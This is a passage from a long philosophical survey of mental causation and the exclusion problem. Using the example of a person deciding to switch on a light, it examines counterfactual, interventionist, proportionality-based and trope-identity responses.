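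Louise Antony replied in 1991 that anomalous monists cannot claim this symmetry. A strict law determines what the firing pattern would have caused without the decision. But if no laws govern the mental, nothing determines what the decision would have caused without its physical properties, so we cannot say that Lena's finger would still have moved.

Antony's reply works against anyone who thinks psychology has no laws at all. Davidson rejected only strict laws, and Lena's habits suggest a looser kind. Her neurons probably fire a little differently each evening, yet when she decides to switch on the light, she almost always does. Antony can still ask whether Davidson is entitled to such regularities, given his reasons for thinking that strict laws are impossible. But that is a problem for Davidson's theory of mind, and a non-reductive physicalist who does not accept the theory can rely on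 the regularities.

Claiming that screening off runs both ways is awkward, because it means accepting both conditionals in Bennett's test, (O1) and (O2), and so granting that her necessary condition for overdetermination is met. Eugene Mills used the same two conditionals in 1996 to argue that a dualist should accept that physical and mental causes overdetermine what we do.

But LePore and Loewer may have conceded too much. Loudness and the virus can each occur without the other, so we know how to imagine a quiet, infectious sneeze. With Lena's decision, we again face the two readings of (O2). If her "physical properties" include *N*⁺, a physicalist thinks it impossible to keep them and remove *M*. If they include only the local pattern *N*, the result depends on how we remove the decision. We don't learn from either reading what the decision contributed when nothing had been removed.

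### Sufficiency under a law

Jerry Fodor thought LePore and Loewer had settled for too little. In 1989 he proposed that a property makes a difference if an event's having it is enough, under a law that allows exceptions, for another event to occur. One such law might be that if a person wants something, believes she can get it by acting in a certain way, and judges that way best, then, other things being equal, she will intend to act that way and will do so. Lena wants the room lit and thinks pressing the switch is the best way to light it. If nobody grabs her arm and she has no cramp, this is enough for her to press it. Fodor thought nobody could reasonably want more than this from a mental property.

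Fodor's test agrees with Honderich's verdict on the green fruit but does not require strict laws, a requirement that had excluded psychology. Davidson and McLaughlin both appealed to laws with exceptions, although Fodor doubted that anomalous monism could accommodate his account.

Kim's objection to tests of this kind is that a law can link an effect to something that merely accompanies its cause. Suppose a knife slices a loaf under a steady lamp. Other things being equal, whenever the knife's shadow crosses the loaf's shadow in that way, the loaf ends up cut. The shadow's movement is therefore sufficient for the cut under a law with exceptions, even though it does not cause the cut.

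Fodor could reply that there is no real law about shadows and loaves, only a regularity that follows from the laws about knives, light and bread. But his critics suspect the same of psychological laws, which may hold only because every realiser of a decision is a physical state that moves fingers. Kim made a similar complaint about LePore and Loewer's test. Something must make it true that Lena's finger would have stayed still without the decision. If it is true only because the decision depends on a firing pattern that does all the causing, the decision is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "freeloader".

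We know that the shadow is idle because we can separate it from the knife. If we switch off the lamp, the knife still cuts, and if we hold a cardboard knife in front of the lamp, its shadow cuts nothing. Neither experiment tests whether a property is sufficient under a law, so Fodor's test needs help from a different kind of test to deal with the shadow. Lena's case has no equivalent of switching off the lamp, since a physicalist thinks that nobody could remove the decision and leave *N*⁺ in place. Kim's example therefore shows that sufficiency under a law is not enough for causal relevance, but it does not show that *M* is like the shadow.

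### Changing the decision

James Woodward based a theory of causation on experiments in *Making Things Happen* (2003). To find out whether a falling barometer reading causes storms, we should push the needle down by hand and see whether a storm follows. Lowering the air pressure over the whole county would be a bad test, because it would move the needle but might also bring on a storm independently of the needle.

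On Woodward's view, which philosophers call interventionism, *X* causes *Y* if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y* while we hold the other relevant causes fixed. In simplified form, an intervention on *X* with respect to *Y* must:

- change *X*, overriding whatever else normally determines it;
- affect *Y*, if at all, only by way of *X*;
- be statistically independent of any cause of *Y* that does not act by way of *X*.

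Pushing the needle meets these requirements, but lowering the pressure does not. Intervening on Lena's decision also seems easy. If someone calls out that a baby is asleep in the room, she will change her mind, and her finger will not move. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued in 2007 that interventionism therefore defeats the case for epiphenomenalism, and that scientists must find out which mental properties have physical effects.

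Baumgartner (2010), in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, argued that Woodward's definitions imply the opposite. Applied to Lena, his reasoning runs as follows.

1. *M* causes the movement of her finger only if an intervention on *M* with respect to that movement is possible.
2. Such an intervention must be independent of every cause of the movement that does not act by way of *M*.
3. *N*⁺ is a cause of the movement.
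4. *N*⁺ does not act by way of *M*, because *M* depends on *N*⁺ without being its effect.
5. So an intervention on *M* must be independent of changes in *N*⁺.
6. But *M* cannot change unless *N*⁺ changes.
7. So no intervention on *M* with respect to the movement is possible, and *M* does not cause it.

The call about the baby is a bad experiment by these standards because it alters Lena's neurons as well as her decision. Such manipulations are usually called "fat-handed", as in Fazzini's *Fat-handed Interventions, Downward Causation and the Limits of Interventionism* (2025). They are like a thumb that presses two keys at once.

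The argument does not use completeness or any claim about overdetermination, so a non-reductive physicalist cannot answer it by accepting two causes. Leaving *N*⁺ out of the set of factors does not help either, because Woodward's requirements on interventions apply to every cause of the effect, listed or not. Baumgartner did not believe the conclusion. He thought only scientific investigation could settle whether mental properties have physical effects, so he took the argument as a reason to give up either Woodward's definitions or the claim that mental properties are distinct from physical ones.

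*The causal efficacy of composites* (Blanchard 2023) extends the argument beyond the mind to a gun fired at close range. Whether the gun fires depends on the states of its particles, and nobody can change whether it fires without changing some of those states. A theory of causation that required an intervention on the firing to leave the particles unchanged would wrongly imply that the firing could not cause the victim's death.

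### Must we hold the realiser fixed?

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that exclusion arguments are mistaken about what we should control for. In the version he published in 2015, he said that we need not control for a property's supervenience base, meaning the properties that fix it non-causally. We therefore need not hold *N*⁺ fixed when we test *M*, although we must hold air pressure fixed when we test the barometer. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that an intervention on a higher-level property changes its realiser at the same time, to match. He says the realiser is not a confounder, which is a rival factor that could produce the effect by itself and mislead the experimenter.

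The exemption looks less like special pleading when we apply it to uncontroversial cases. Suppose a baby cried in a bath at 43 degrees, and we want to know whether it cried because the water was hotter than 40. Nobody would require us to lower the water below 40 while keeping it at 43, which is impossible. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, points out that for any factor, we can define others that are logically related to it in this way. If we had to hold them all fixed, nothing could cause anything.

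Weslake builds the exemption into the theory in a more general way. On his account, two factors can appear in the same causal model only if we could, in principle, set each independently of the other. *M* and *N*⁺ fail this condition, so no model contains both. He then requires an intervention to avoid other routes to the effect only within models that can contain the factor we are testing. On this view, something can be a confounder only if we could manipulate it separately from that factor.

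This version also treats physicalists and dualists differently, as Bennett's test did. Dualists must allow interventions that change *M* and nothing physical. If completeness is true, no such intervention would move a finger, so *M* would have no physical effects.

Leaving *N*⁺ out of the model can seem to conceal relevant evidence, a concern Blanchard raises about a similar proposal. Modellers agree that a model should not omit anything that might create a misleading correlation between the factors it contains, and a defender of exclusion thinks that *N*⁺ creates one. Weslake's rule does not refute this view, because it presupposes that only separable factors can mislead us. But a rule that counts inseparable factors as misleading too disqualifies the heat of the bath and the firing of the gun along with Lena's decision.

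Baumgartner raises a more troublesome objection. Suppose we accept the exemption, change Lena's decision, and find that her finger stays still. The revised test then counts *M* as a cause. But every experiment the exemption permits will come out the same whether *M* and *N*⁺ both cause her finger to move or *N*⁺ alone causes it and *M* merely accompanies *N*⁺, so the test provides no evidence against the epiphenomenalist. Baumgartner adds that this breaks Woodward's own principle that causal claims cannot differ unless they differ about what someone could manipulate.

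Woodward held in 2008 that two competing causal claims must make different predictions about some coherent intervention, and that otherwise at least one of them lacks a clear sense. An interventionist could therefore say that the epiphenomenalist has not described a second possibility, because "*M* merely goes along with *N*⁺" would mean that changing *M* while keeping *N*⁺ would leave the movement as it was, and no such change is possible. Someone like Kim will not be satisfied, since he thinks of causing as producing and can ask which property did the producing even when no experiment could settle the question. So the dispute depends on whether there is more to causing than making a difference under manipulation.

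Baetu, in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, objects that a study with an uncontrolled confounder cannot decide between rival explanations, whatever the confounder's metaphysical status. He adds that most biomedical experiments do not hold every background factor fixed but compare a treated group with a similar untreated one, which doesn't require knowing in advance which factors depend on which. This is a fair warning, since scientists may be wrong about whether one property fixes another. But a placebo can separate a drug from a patient's expectation of getting better, and no placebo could separate *M* from *N*⁺. If physicalism is true, a study that fails to separate them is not missing a control that a better study could add.

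The argument has continued in neuroscience, over which parts of a system belong to the mechanism for something it does. Carl Craver proposed in 2007 that a part belongs if changing it would change the whole activity and changing the whole activity would change it. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, restate the difficulty that nobody can intervene cleanly on the whole, because every change in it involves a change in some part. Craver and his colleagues answered in 2021 by having the experimenter start the activity instead, for example by tapping a worm on the head to make it crawl and seeing which neurons respond. Baumgartner and Casini agree that this is an ordinary causal experiment, but they note that the tap changes the input to the crawling and leaves the mechanism untouched. Calling out about the baby likewise gives Lena's brain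 a new input, which changes her neurons and her decision together. It therefore shows that her reasons and her movements are connected, but not what the decision contributes beyond its realiser.

Two papers argue against Woodward's exemption. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) says it is unjustified to relax the definition of an intervention merely to allow causation by supervening states, and requires an intervention on the higher level that does not directly affect the lower one. *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations* (2026) argues that a property cannot cause changes in what it supervenes on, since any change in the property already depends on a change there. The second paper's claim seems right, but Lena's friend can accept it. She says that the decision moved Lena's finger, and she does not need to say that it caused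 changes in the neurons by which Lena decided.

Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) accept that exclusion is a problem for interventionists. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, they treat the mental as depending on the physical only probabilistically. This avoids the sixth step in Baumgartner's argument, but physicalists who think that the physical facts determine the mental ones would have to give up that view to accept it.

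### Properties that depend on the real cause

So far the exemption has covered only *N*⁺, which includes all the surroundings that make the firing a decision. Weslake points out that most non-reductive physicalists also have to consider the local pattern *N*, because many of them think that what a mental state is about depends partly on things outside the brain. Lena's decision is about the lamp in her room partly because she has dealt with that lamp. If she had spent her life with another lamp that looked exactly the same, her neurons might have fired the same way, but her decision would have been about the other lamp.

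Since *N* alone does not fix *M*, we can put both in one model. If we hold *N* fixed and change what the decision is about by changing which lamp she knows, her finger moves the same way, and *M* seems to make no difference. If we instead hold the surroundings fixed, we can change *M* only by changing her neurons, and then her finger may well stay still. The two models therefore give different results for *M*. On Woodward's theory, something is a cause if it is a cause in at least one suitable model, so *M* counts as a cause.

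Weslake admits that this verdict is too easy to reach. He takes from Michael Rescorla the example of a pocket calculator, whose internal states have meanings that depend on their physical properties and on how people interpret them. If we hold the interpretation fixed and change a state's meaning by changing its physical properties, the calculator displays a different answer. The meaning therefore passes the test, but few people think that meanings cause what a calculator displays. A match that lights in the presence of air is a case with the same structure. Air consists of oxygen and other gases, so if we hold the other gases fixed, we can remove the air only by removing the oxygen, and then the match does not light. The presence of air therefore passes the test too, but here we are happy to say that it helped the match to light. Interventionists still need to explain how the air differs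 from the calculator's meanings, and to give a reason for thinking that decisions are like the air.

Blanchard gives a counterexample to Woodward's exemption. A court can find a defendant guilty only if all three judges vote to convict. The first judge grows nervous whenever she votes to convict, because she fears punishing an innocent person. Nobody tells her the verdict, so her nervousness comes from her vote alone. But the verdict supervenes on the votes, so the exemption lets us change the verdict by changing her vote. She then stays calm, and the verdict wrongly passes the test for causing her nervousness.

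The same reasoning applies to Lena's brain. Suppose that an even number of neurons fired. The evenness depends on the firing, so the exemption allows us to make the number odd in any way we like, including by silencing every neuron but one. Her finger would then have stayed still, so the evenness counts as a cause of the movement, which is absurd. LePore and Loewer's test avoids this result because it concerns what would have happened in the situation most like the actual one in which the number was odd. The number would probably have been larger or smaller by one, and Lena would still have pressed the switch.

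Critics are therefore right to complain that a property can pass any of these tests by depending on the real cause, so passing does not prove that the property mattered. But this dependence does not prove that the property was irrelevant. The presence of air depends on the presence of oxygen, and the heat of a bath depends on the motion of its molecules, yet air and heat can both matter to an effect. Critics also assume that only the underlying property can be the real cause, which is what the friend and the physiologist disagree about.

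Woodward has proposed a further requirement, that changing a higher-level property should have the same effect however its realisers bring the change about. This rules out the evenness, because some ways of making the number odd would stop Lena's finger and others would not, and it rules out the court's verdict for the same reason. Weslake observes, however, that it also seems to rule out the air, since removing only the nitrogen would leave the match alight. Lena's decision comes closer to meeting the requirement than the evenness does. Most changes that would have made the event something other than a decision to switch on the light would also have kept her finger still, but she might have decided to press the switch just to hear it click. How closely a property has to fit its effect is a question about proportionality, the idea that a cause should be neither too specific nor too general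 for its effect.

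## Can a multiply realised property suit an effect better than its realiser does?

A pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck at red things and nothing else, pecks at a scarlet square. Stephen Yablo, who used this example in "Mental Causation" (1992), thought it better to say that she pecked because the square was red than because it was scarlet. The exact shade made no difference, since she would have pecked at a crimson square too. "Coloured" would be too general, because she would have ignored a green one.

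Yablo concluded that causes should be proportional to their effects. A cause should include what the effect required and leave out most of what it did not. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) finds a weaker and a stronger claim in his treatment of the example. The weaker claim is that it is better to say that the red colour caused the pecking than that the scarlet colour did. The stronger claim is that the first statement is true and the second is false.

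If the stronger claim holds for brains as well as pigeons, it reverses the exclusion argument. *M* looked superfluous in that argument because *N* was enough to move Lena's finger. But if Lena would have pressed the switch anyway through a slightly different firing pattern, then *N*, like scarlet, was enough for the effect but more specific than the effect required.

### Red, scarlet and firing patterns

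Philosophers call red a determinable and its shades, such as scarlet and crimson, its determinates. Being scarlet is a specific way of being red, so everything scarlet must be red, but a red thing need not be scarlet. Yablo proposed that a mental property is related to its realisers as red is to its shades. Multiple realisation fits this proposal well, because a comprehensive enough physical property guarantees *M*, while *M* does not guarantee that physical property.

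The proposal gives Yablo two replies to the exclusion argument. One is that a property does not compete with its own determinates. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo compares a determinable to a part of its determinate, in the sense of a less demanding condition rather than a smaller region. If Sophie had learned to peck only at patches that were both red and round, a patch's being red and round would be enough to make her peck, but nobody would conclude that its redness was irrelevant.

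The other reply is proportionality, which Yablo states in terms of screening off, the relation in which the virus stood to the loudness of Alice's sneeze. On his principle, *c* causes *e* only if:

- no part of *c* screens off *c* from *e*; and
- *c* screens off from *e* whatever *c* is part of.

The square's being scarlet fails the test because its being red, which is part of its being scarlet, would have made Sophie peck without it. The square's being red passes because its being coloured does not screen it off. Sophie would not have pecked at a coloured square that was not red. In Lena's case, *M* screens off *N* if her finger would still have moved had she made the same decision through a different pattern. That conditional is (O1) in Bennett's test for overdetermination, so Yablo needs (O1) to be true, but Kroedel doubts it.

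Douglas Ehring, Eric Funkhouser and Sven Walter argued that realisers are not related to mental properties as shades are to colours, so realisation is a different relation from determination. Two shades of red are alike in colour and also differ in colour. But two firing patterns could realise exactly the same decision, and we learn nothing more about what Lena decided by finding out that her neurons fired at 102 hertz instead of 100.

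Worley (1997), in *Determination and mental causation*, reached the same conclusion from a fuller account of determination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* illustrates her account with triangles. The features that make a figure a triangle, such as being closed and having three sides, are among those that make it an equilateral triangle. Worley argued that mental and physical properties do not meet the requirements for determination, whether we identify mental events with physical ones or treat mental states as dispositions.

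Cox (2008), in *Crimson brain, red mind*, adds that determinates of one determinable are incompatible. A square cannot be both scarlet and crimson all over, but a creature with two nervous systems might be able to realise a single pain in both at once.

Jessica Wilson replied on Yablo's behalf in *Determination, realization and mental causation* (2009) and elsewhere that mental and physical properties need not be related in every way as colours and their shades are. Having the determinate need only be a specific way of having the determinable. If we have fixed a colour's brightness and saturation but not its hue, adding a hue makes the colour more specific. Wilson suggested that a pain whose feel is already settled could likewise become more specific by acquiring a neural value. This is coherent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that a description of neurons, however detailed, does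 not describe a more specific pain. Proportionality does not depend on the comparison with colour, though, because one property can fit an effect better than another even if the two are not related as red is to scarlet.

### Causes as difference-makers

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), build proportionality into a definition of causation that does not mention determinables. On their account, the presence of *F* makes a difference to the presence of *G* if and only if both of these conditionals are true:

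- **Presence:** *F* is present □→ *G* is present.
- **Absence:** *F* is absent □→ *G* is absent.

They illustrate this with a drug that cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 milligrams or more. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. "A dose above 50 milligrams" fails the presence condition, because a similar patient who took 100 would not have recovered. "A dose of exactly 150 milligrams" fails the absence condition, because a patient who took 200 instead would have recovered too. "A dose of at least 150 milligrams" meets both conditions, so that property made the difference.

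On the standard account of conditionals, no other situation is as close to the actual situation as the actual situation itself. The presence condition would then be trivially true of any two things that actually occurred. List and Menzies therefore allow several situations to tie for closest, so *G* must be present in all of the closest situations where *F* is present, not just in the actual one.

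They apply the definition to an experiment that Woodward first discussed in this connection. Richard Andersen's team at Caltech recorded individual neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 per cent accuracy. Many different firing sequences give the same average rate, so many detailed patterns can realise one intention. If a monkey had not intended to reach for a piece of fruit, it would not have done so. But if its neurons had fired in a slightly different order, it would presumably have had the same intention and reached anyway. The intention therefore meets both conditions, but the exact sequence fails the absence condition.

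Kim would reply that this changes the subject, because by causation he meant producing an effect, which is more than dependence. List and Menzies answer that neither he nor Anscombe, on whom he relied, explained what production is. If a cause produces an effect just by being reliably sufficient for it, then a man's taking contraceptive pills produces his not getting pregnant. Kim later appealed to transfers of energy, but Kroedel's point about muscles is an objection to that.

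### When each level excludes the other

With causation understood as difference-making, we can ask when a mental property and its realiser both cause the same effect. List and Menzies prove that if *N* realises *M* on some occasion, both make a difference to *E* exactly when these conditions hold:

- *E* is present in all the closest situations with *M*.
- *E* is absent in all the closest situations without *M*.
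- *E* is absent in any of the closest situations without *N* that still have *M*.

List and Menzies call a relation that meets the last condition realisation-sensitive. Lena's decision would be a realisation-sensitive cause if even a small change in how her brain realised it would have kept her finger still. If her finger would still have moved under some of those changes, the relation is realisation-insensitive, and the decision made a difference while *N* did not. They call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes its realiser as a cause.

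Upwards exclusion can also occur. If Sophie had learned to peck only at crimson things, a square's being crimson would make a difference to her pecking, but its being red would not. A monkey might make some very specific movement only when its neurons fire in one particular sequence, although other sequences realise the same intention. The sequence, not the intention, would then make a difference to that movement.

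So whether a physical cause excludes a mental one depends on the system, and Kim was wrong to treat the meaning of "cause" as settling it. The answer also depends on how finely we specify *N*, as the truth of (O1) did. Lena's decision is probably realisation-insensitive if *N* is an exact firing rate, but it may be realisation-sensitive if *N* is the firing of a particular kind of fibre.

List and Menzies expect most mental causes to be realisation-insensitive because people are reluctant to call something a cause if slight changes in the circumstances would have prevented its effect. They take an example from David Lewis, who imagined writing a reference that gets someone a job. A rival candidate therefore takes a job in another city, marries there and has descendants, one of whom dies. The death depends on the reference, since that person would otherwise never have existed. But many small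 changes along the way would have broken the connection, so hardly anyone would say that the reference caused the death.

### Four brain states

A simplified example shows how both kinds of exclusion can arise in one brain. Suppose that Lena's brain must be in one of four equally likely states, *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃ and *P*₄. *P*₁ and *P*₂ each realise her decision to switch on the light, and in either state her finger moves. In *P*₃ and *P*₄ she decides nothing and her finger stays still. This evening her brain is in *P*₁.

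Her finger is certain to move if she makes the decision and certain to stay still if she does not. It is also certain to move if she is in *P*₁, but if she is not, the probability that it moves is still 1/3, because it moves in one of the three remaining states. The decision therefore makes more difference to the movement than *P*₁ does.

Now suppose we want to explain the path her finger took, to a fraction of a millimetre, and that only *P*₁ produces that path. Half of her decisions to switch on the light are realised by *P*₂ and lead to some other path, so *P*₁ suits this effect better than the mental property it realises does.

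| Effect | Probability with *M* | Without *M* | Probability with *P*₁ | Without *P*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finger moves | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| The finger takes this exact path | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

We can also measure the fit with information theory. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation* (2023) proposes this for higher-level causes in general. One standard measure, mutual information, is the amount by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. We start with one bit of uncertainty about whether Lena's finger will move. Learning whether she has made the decision removes all of it, while learning whether she is in *P*₁ removes about 0.31 bits. Our uncertainty about the exact path is about 0.81 bits. Learning whether she is in *P*₁ removes all of that, while learning whether she has made the decision removes about 0.31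 bits.

This illustration is probabilistic and differs from List and Menzies's own test, which considers the situations closest to the actual one and which they apply only to deterministic cases. On their test, whether *P*₁ made a difference depends on which state Lena's brain would otherwise have been in. If it would have been in *P*₂, her finger would still have moved, so *P*₁ made no difference, but if it would have been in *P*₃, her finger would have stayed still, so *P*₁ did make a difference.

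*List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (Jäger 2021) objects to verdicts of this kind. Suppose that scientists put a crimson disc and a blue disc in a box, draw out the crimson one and show it to Sophie, who pecks. If the disc had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and Sophie would not have pecked. So its being crimson passes List and Menzies's test, although Sophie is still indifferent to the exact shade. *Strong Proportionality and Causal Claims* (McDonald 2020) describes Laura Franklin-Hall's related objection to versions of proportionality that use causal models, which is that we can make almost any cause proportional by choosing which alternatives to include.

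Jäger's remedy, which goes back to Yablo, is that a cause must be required for its effect. This means that the effect would not have occurred if the cause had been absent but something less specific that the cause guarantees had been present. Being crimson fails this test whatever is in the box, since Sophie would have pecked at a disc that was red but not crimson. Likewise, *P*₁ is not required for the movement of Lena's finger, even if her brain would have been in *P*₃ had it not been in *P*₁.

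The remedy needs a restriction, because any cause guarantees many less specific things. Suppose Sophie also pecks at worms. The disc's being red guarantees that it is either red or has a worm attached. If it had met this condition without being red, it would have had a worm attached, and Sophie would still have pecked. So its being red is not required for the pecking either. Jäger excludes such badly disjunctive conditions, whose separate parts are much more natural than the whole. He thinks mental properties are not like this, since being in pain seems at least as natural as any of the detailed neural states that might realise it.

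But even if the decision fits the movement better than *P*₁ does, some other physical property may fit it equally well. In the example, being in *P*₁ or *P*₂ goes with the movement exactly as the decision does. Jäger could exclude that property as a contrived disjunction. The average firing rates in the monkey experiment are harder to exclude because they are physical, measurable and distinctive of each intention. If the monkey reaches for the fruit whenever its neurons fire at a certain average rate, then that rate passes the difference-making test, as the intention does. So proportionality counts against the most detailed physical causes but not against physical causes in general.

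### Is the realiser no longer a cause?

If Lena's decision excludes *N*, then the physiologist who cited *N* as the cause of the movement was mistaken. Bermúdez and Cahen (2015), in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, argue that a physicalist should not accept this, because it conflicts with completeness. They consider three ways of defending downwards exclusion.

Menzies could give up completeness, and he came to accept that some physical effects have no physical difference-maker. Bermúdez and Cahen reply that completeness is the main reason for being a physicalist. Menzies could instead hold that mental causes are always realisation-sensitive, so that realisers are causes too. But then a small change in Lena's neurons would prevent her decision from moving her finger. This is hard to reconcile with multiple realisation, which was the main reason for distinguishing *M* from *N*.

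The most promising option is to weaken completeness, so that every physical effect needs only a sufficient physical condition, not a physical cause. *N* is still sufficient for the movement, even if it is too specific to count as its cause. Bermúdez and Cahen object by asking whether the decision or *N* explains the movement. If the decision does, physics can't explain every physical event. If *N* does, we must give up the principle that an event would not have occurred without whatever explains it, since Lena's finger would have moved without *N*.

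They overlook broader physical properties. If the firing patterns that would have moved Lena's finger share some physical property, as the monkeys' patterns share an average rate, then that property is a physical difference-maker and completeness still holds. Physical explanations need not mention every detail. We can explain why a bath is too hot by citing the water's temperature, without tracking its molecules.

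The drawback of this answer is that *M* now has a better-matched rival, the broader physical property *R*. If Lena would not have made the decision without *R*, there are no nearby situations in which she decides but *R* is absent. List and Menzies's last condition then has nothing to rule out, and *M* and *R* both make a difference. Their account allows this, so *R* does not exclude *M*. But anyone who already thought that two properties cannot both be responsible for one effect will say the same about *M* and *R*, and an identity theorist will say that they are one property.

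### Causes that are too specific

Proportionality can also count against the decision as a cause, since Lena's finger would have moved in the same way if she had only wanted to hear the switch click. Deciding to press the switch is less specific than deciding to press it in order to light the room, and it would have been enough. If an overly specific event is not a cause, then her decision to switch on the light did not move her finger, and the friend's explanation is false. Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, argues that disproportionate mental causes are counterexamples to Yablo's account and to every other account on which mental states compete with their realisers. He thinks that accounts without this competition have a significant advantage.

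Yablo had noticed a related threat. If Lena had lived with the other, identical-looking lamp, the same inner state would still have moved her finger, so that state seems to screen off her decision about this lamp. Yablo replies that proportionality requires only that a cause not be screened off by its own parts, and that many mental states do not have a particular inner state as a part. In his example, he becomes anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. No description of his inner states could sum up all the ways of thinking of oneself as being in Paris, so the belief fits the anxiety better than any inner state does.

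Yablo adds that the threat relies on a much stronger requirement, which he calls superproportionality, that a cause must screen off every rival and be screened off by none. If each candidate is as likely as not to screen off any other, there is a 56 per cent chance that neither of two candidates meets the requirement, and a 98 per cent chance that none of five does. He admits that these figures are crude, but they show how easily the requirement would leave effects without causes.

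Yablo's own, weaker principle also seems to rule out ordinary causes. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but another poison would have killed him too, so his drinking hemlock appears too specific to have caused his death. Vaassen (2022), in *Halfway Proportionality*, discusses this case and that of Dougie, who wears a hat only on weekdays. One Friday he checks his calendar and puts on his hat. It seems true both that he did so because the calendar showed it was Friday and that he did so because it showed it was a weekday.

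Vaassen therefore keeps only half of the principle. A cause must be enough for its effect, which rules out causes that are too general, but it may be more specific than the effect requires. If Dougie wears boots only on Fridays, for example, it is false that he put them on because the calendar showed a weekday. On this view, the square's being scarlet and its being red both caused Sophie to peck, and *N* and *M* can both have moved Lena's finger. Vaassen admits that this half of the principle does not block exclusion arguments by itself.

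Touborg (2022), in *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events*, defends the whole principle against ordinary examples by applying it only within a limited range of events. Hemlock may be proportional to the death if the only alternative we consider is a cup of wine, but not if we also consider arsenic. This makes it easier to say that people who blame the hemlock are right. But *N* can then also be a proportional cause whenever we leave out Lena's other possible firing patterns, so the principle no longer favours the friend over the physiologist in every context.

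McDonnell, Weslake and Woodward accept that proportional causes tend to give better explanations, but they think a disproportionate cause is still a cause. McDonnell also gives a case of pre-emption, in which one cause acts before a backup can. Suzy throws the only rock and breaks a window, but Billy would have thrown it if she had not. Her throw fails List and Menzies's absence condition, while "a child's throw" passes it, yet Suzy's throw broke the window. List and Menzies had set such cases aside, but the example suggests that their test identifies what the effect depended on, and that this is not always what caused it.

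If McDonnell is right, proportionality does not answer the exclusion argument, because that argument concerns which properties are causes. But proportionality could still make the explanation Lena's friend gives better than the physiologist's, even if both are true.

Sober and Shapiro, in *Against proportionality* (2012), reject even this more modest role. They criticise attempts to justify the requirement by the meaning of causal claims or by the practice of making them, on the grounds that causal claims are contrastive, meaning that they compare what happened with some alternative. The square's being scarlet rather than green caused Sophie to peck, but its being scarlet rather than crimson did not. Once we name the alternative, "scarlet" need not be too specific. Similarly, Lena's being in *P*₁ rather than *P*₃ made her finger move, but her being in *P*₁ rather than *P*₂ did not. This seems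 the most natural way to allow both the friend and the physiologist to be right, because each can state a contrast that makes the claim true. It leaves open whether the friend's contrast, between deciding and not deciding, is anything more than a contrast between groups of physical states.

### Explaining different features of the movement

The four-state example suggests another way to reconcile the two explanations. The decision fits the fact that Lena's finger moved, and *P*₁ fits the exact path it took, so perhaps the friend and the physiologist are explaining different features of one effect, just as loudness and the virus explained different effects of Alice's sneeze. Marras and Dretske made proposals of this kind, and the four-place statement of causal relevance allows for them. *Mental Effects* also considers the right level at which to describe an effect, as well as its cause, and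 notes that high-resolution data have made choosing a level a practical question for scientists.

If the mental and physical explanations are to account for different features of an event, we must deny that whatever causes one feature also causes the more general or more specific features that go with it. Lei Zhong denied this in 2014. Suppose a machine places a red patch in front of a pigeon whenever someone presses a button, but the button does not determine the shade. Pressing the button causes a red patch to appear, but on Zhong's view it does not cause a scarlet patch to appear, even if the patch is scarlet. Similarly, Lena's decision could cause her finger to move without causing it to take that exact path.

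It is harder to deny that a specific property causes a more general feature of the effect. A finger cannot take an exact path without moving, so whatever was enough for the path was enough for the movement. *P*₁ is therefore a sufficient physical condition for the movement, which is the feature that the friend explains. We can still deny that *P*₁ caused the movement because it was too specific, but that argument relies on proportionality, and the division between features adds little to it. Someone who accepts only Vaassen's half of the principle has no reason to deny that *P*₁ caused the movement.

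The friend might instead claim to explain a feature that is not physical, such as the movement's being something Lena did on purpose. That would avoid competition with physiology, but it would also concede that her decision does not explain why her finger moved, which is what the friend set out to explain. To explain why the finger moved at all, the decision still has to compete with *R*, which is as general as the movement requires.

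The decision has a clearer advantage when we are explaining a pattern of behaviour rather than a single movement. Suppose we ask why people, octopuses and creatures with entirely different nervous systems all operate switches when they want light. Their brains may share no natural physical property, and so have no counterpart of *R*, in which case "they decided to" would fit the whole pattern better than any physical description. But only one human brain was involved when Lena pressed the switch at 7.14, so a physical property covering just the patterns of activity available to that brain would have been broad enough to explain her movement.

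## Can the mental property and the physical property be a single instance?

Bennett, Yablo, and List and Menzies all accept that *M* and *N* are two properties, and try to show that *M* can still matter to the movement of Lena's finger. David Robb, John Heil and Douglas Ehring think the word "property" has confused the debate because it has two meanings. Nanay explains them with two neighbours who own black cars of exactly the same shade. In one sense the cars share a single property, blackness, which philosophers call a type, but in another sense each car has its own blackness, which no other car can have and which philosophers call a property instance, or trope.

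Instances seem better suited than types to producing effects. The philosopher Keith Campbell observed that when a stove burns you, its enamel and iron frame do not cause the burn, and neither does temperature in general. The cause is the temperature this stove has today, not the temperature it had yesterday.

On the view that Robb, Heil and Ehring defend, Lena's deciding at 7.14 and her neurons' firing in pattern *N* at 7.14 are one property instance, which belongs to two types. Creatures can have *M* without *N*, so the types differ. But on this view there was only one instance in Lena's brain, so no second instance competed with it as a cause.

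### How the ambiguity removes the conflict

Robb (2013), in *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, reduces the problem to three claims that seem incompatible:

- **Efficacy:** some mental properties have physical effects.
- **Closure:** a property has physical effects only if it is itself physical.
- **Dualism:** no mental property is also a physical property.

Closure is stronger than the completeness of the physical. It is roughly completeness plus the claims that one sufficient cause excludes others and that our actions are not overdetermined.

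Efficacy and closure are about what produces effects, and Robb takes that to be instances. The usual argument for dualism is multiple realisation, which is about types. It shows that no physical type matches pain in every creature that can feel it. It does not show that the pain in one octopus at one moment is something other than a physical instance in that octopus. If we replace "property" with the word that fits each claim, we get:

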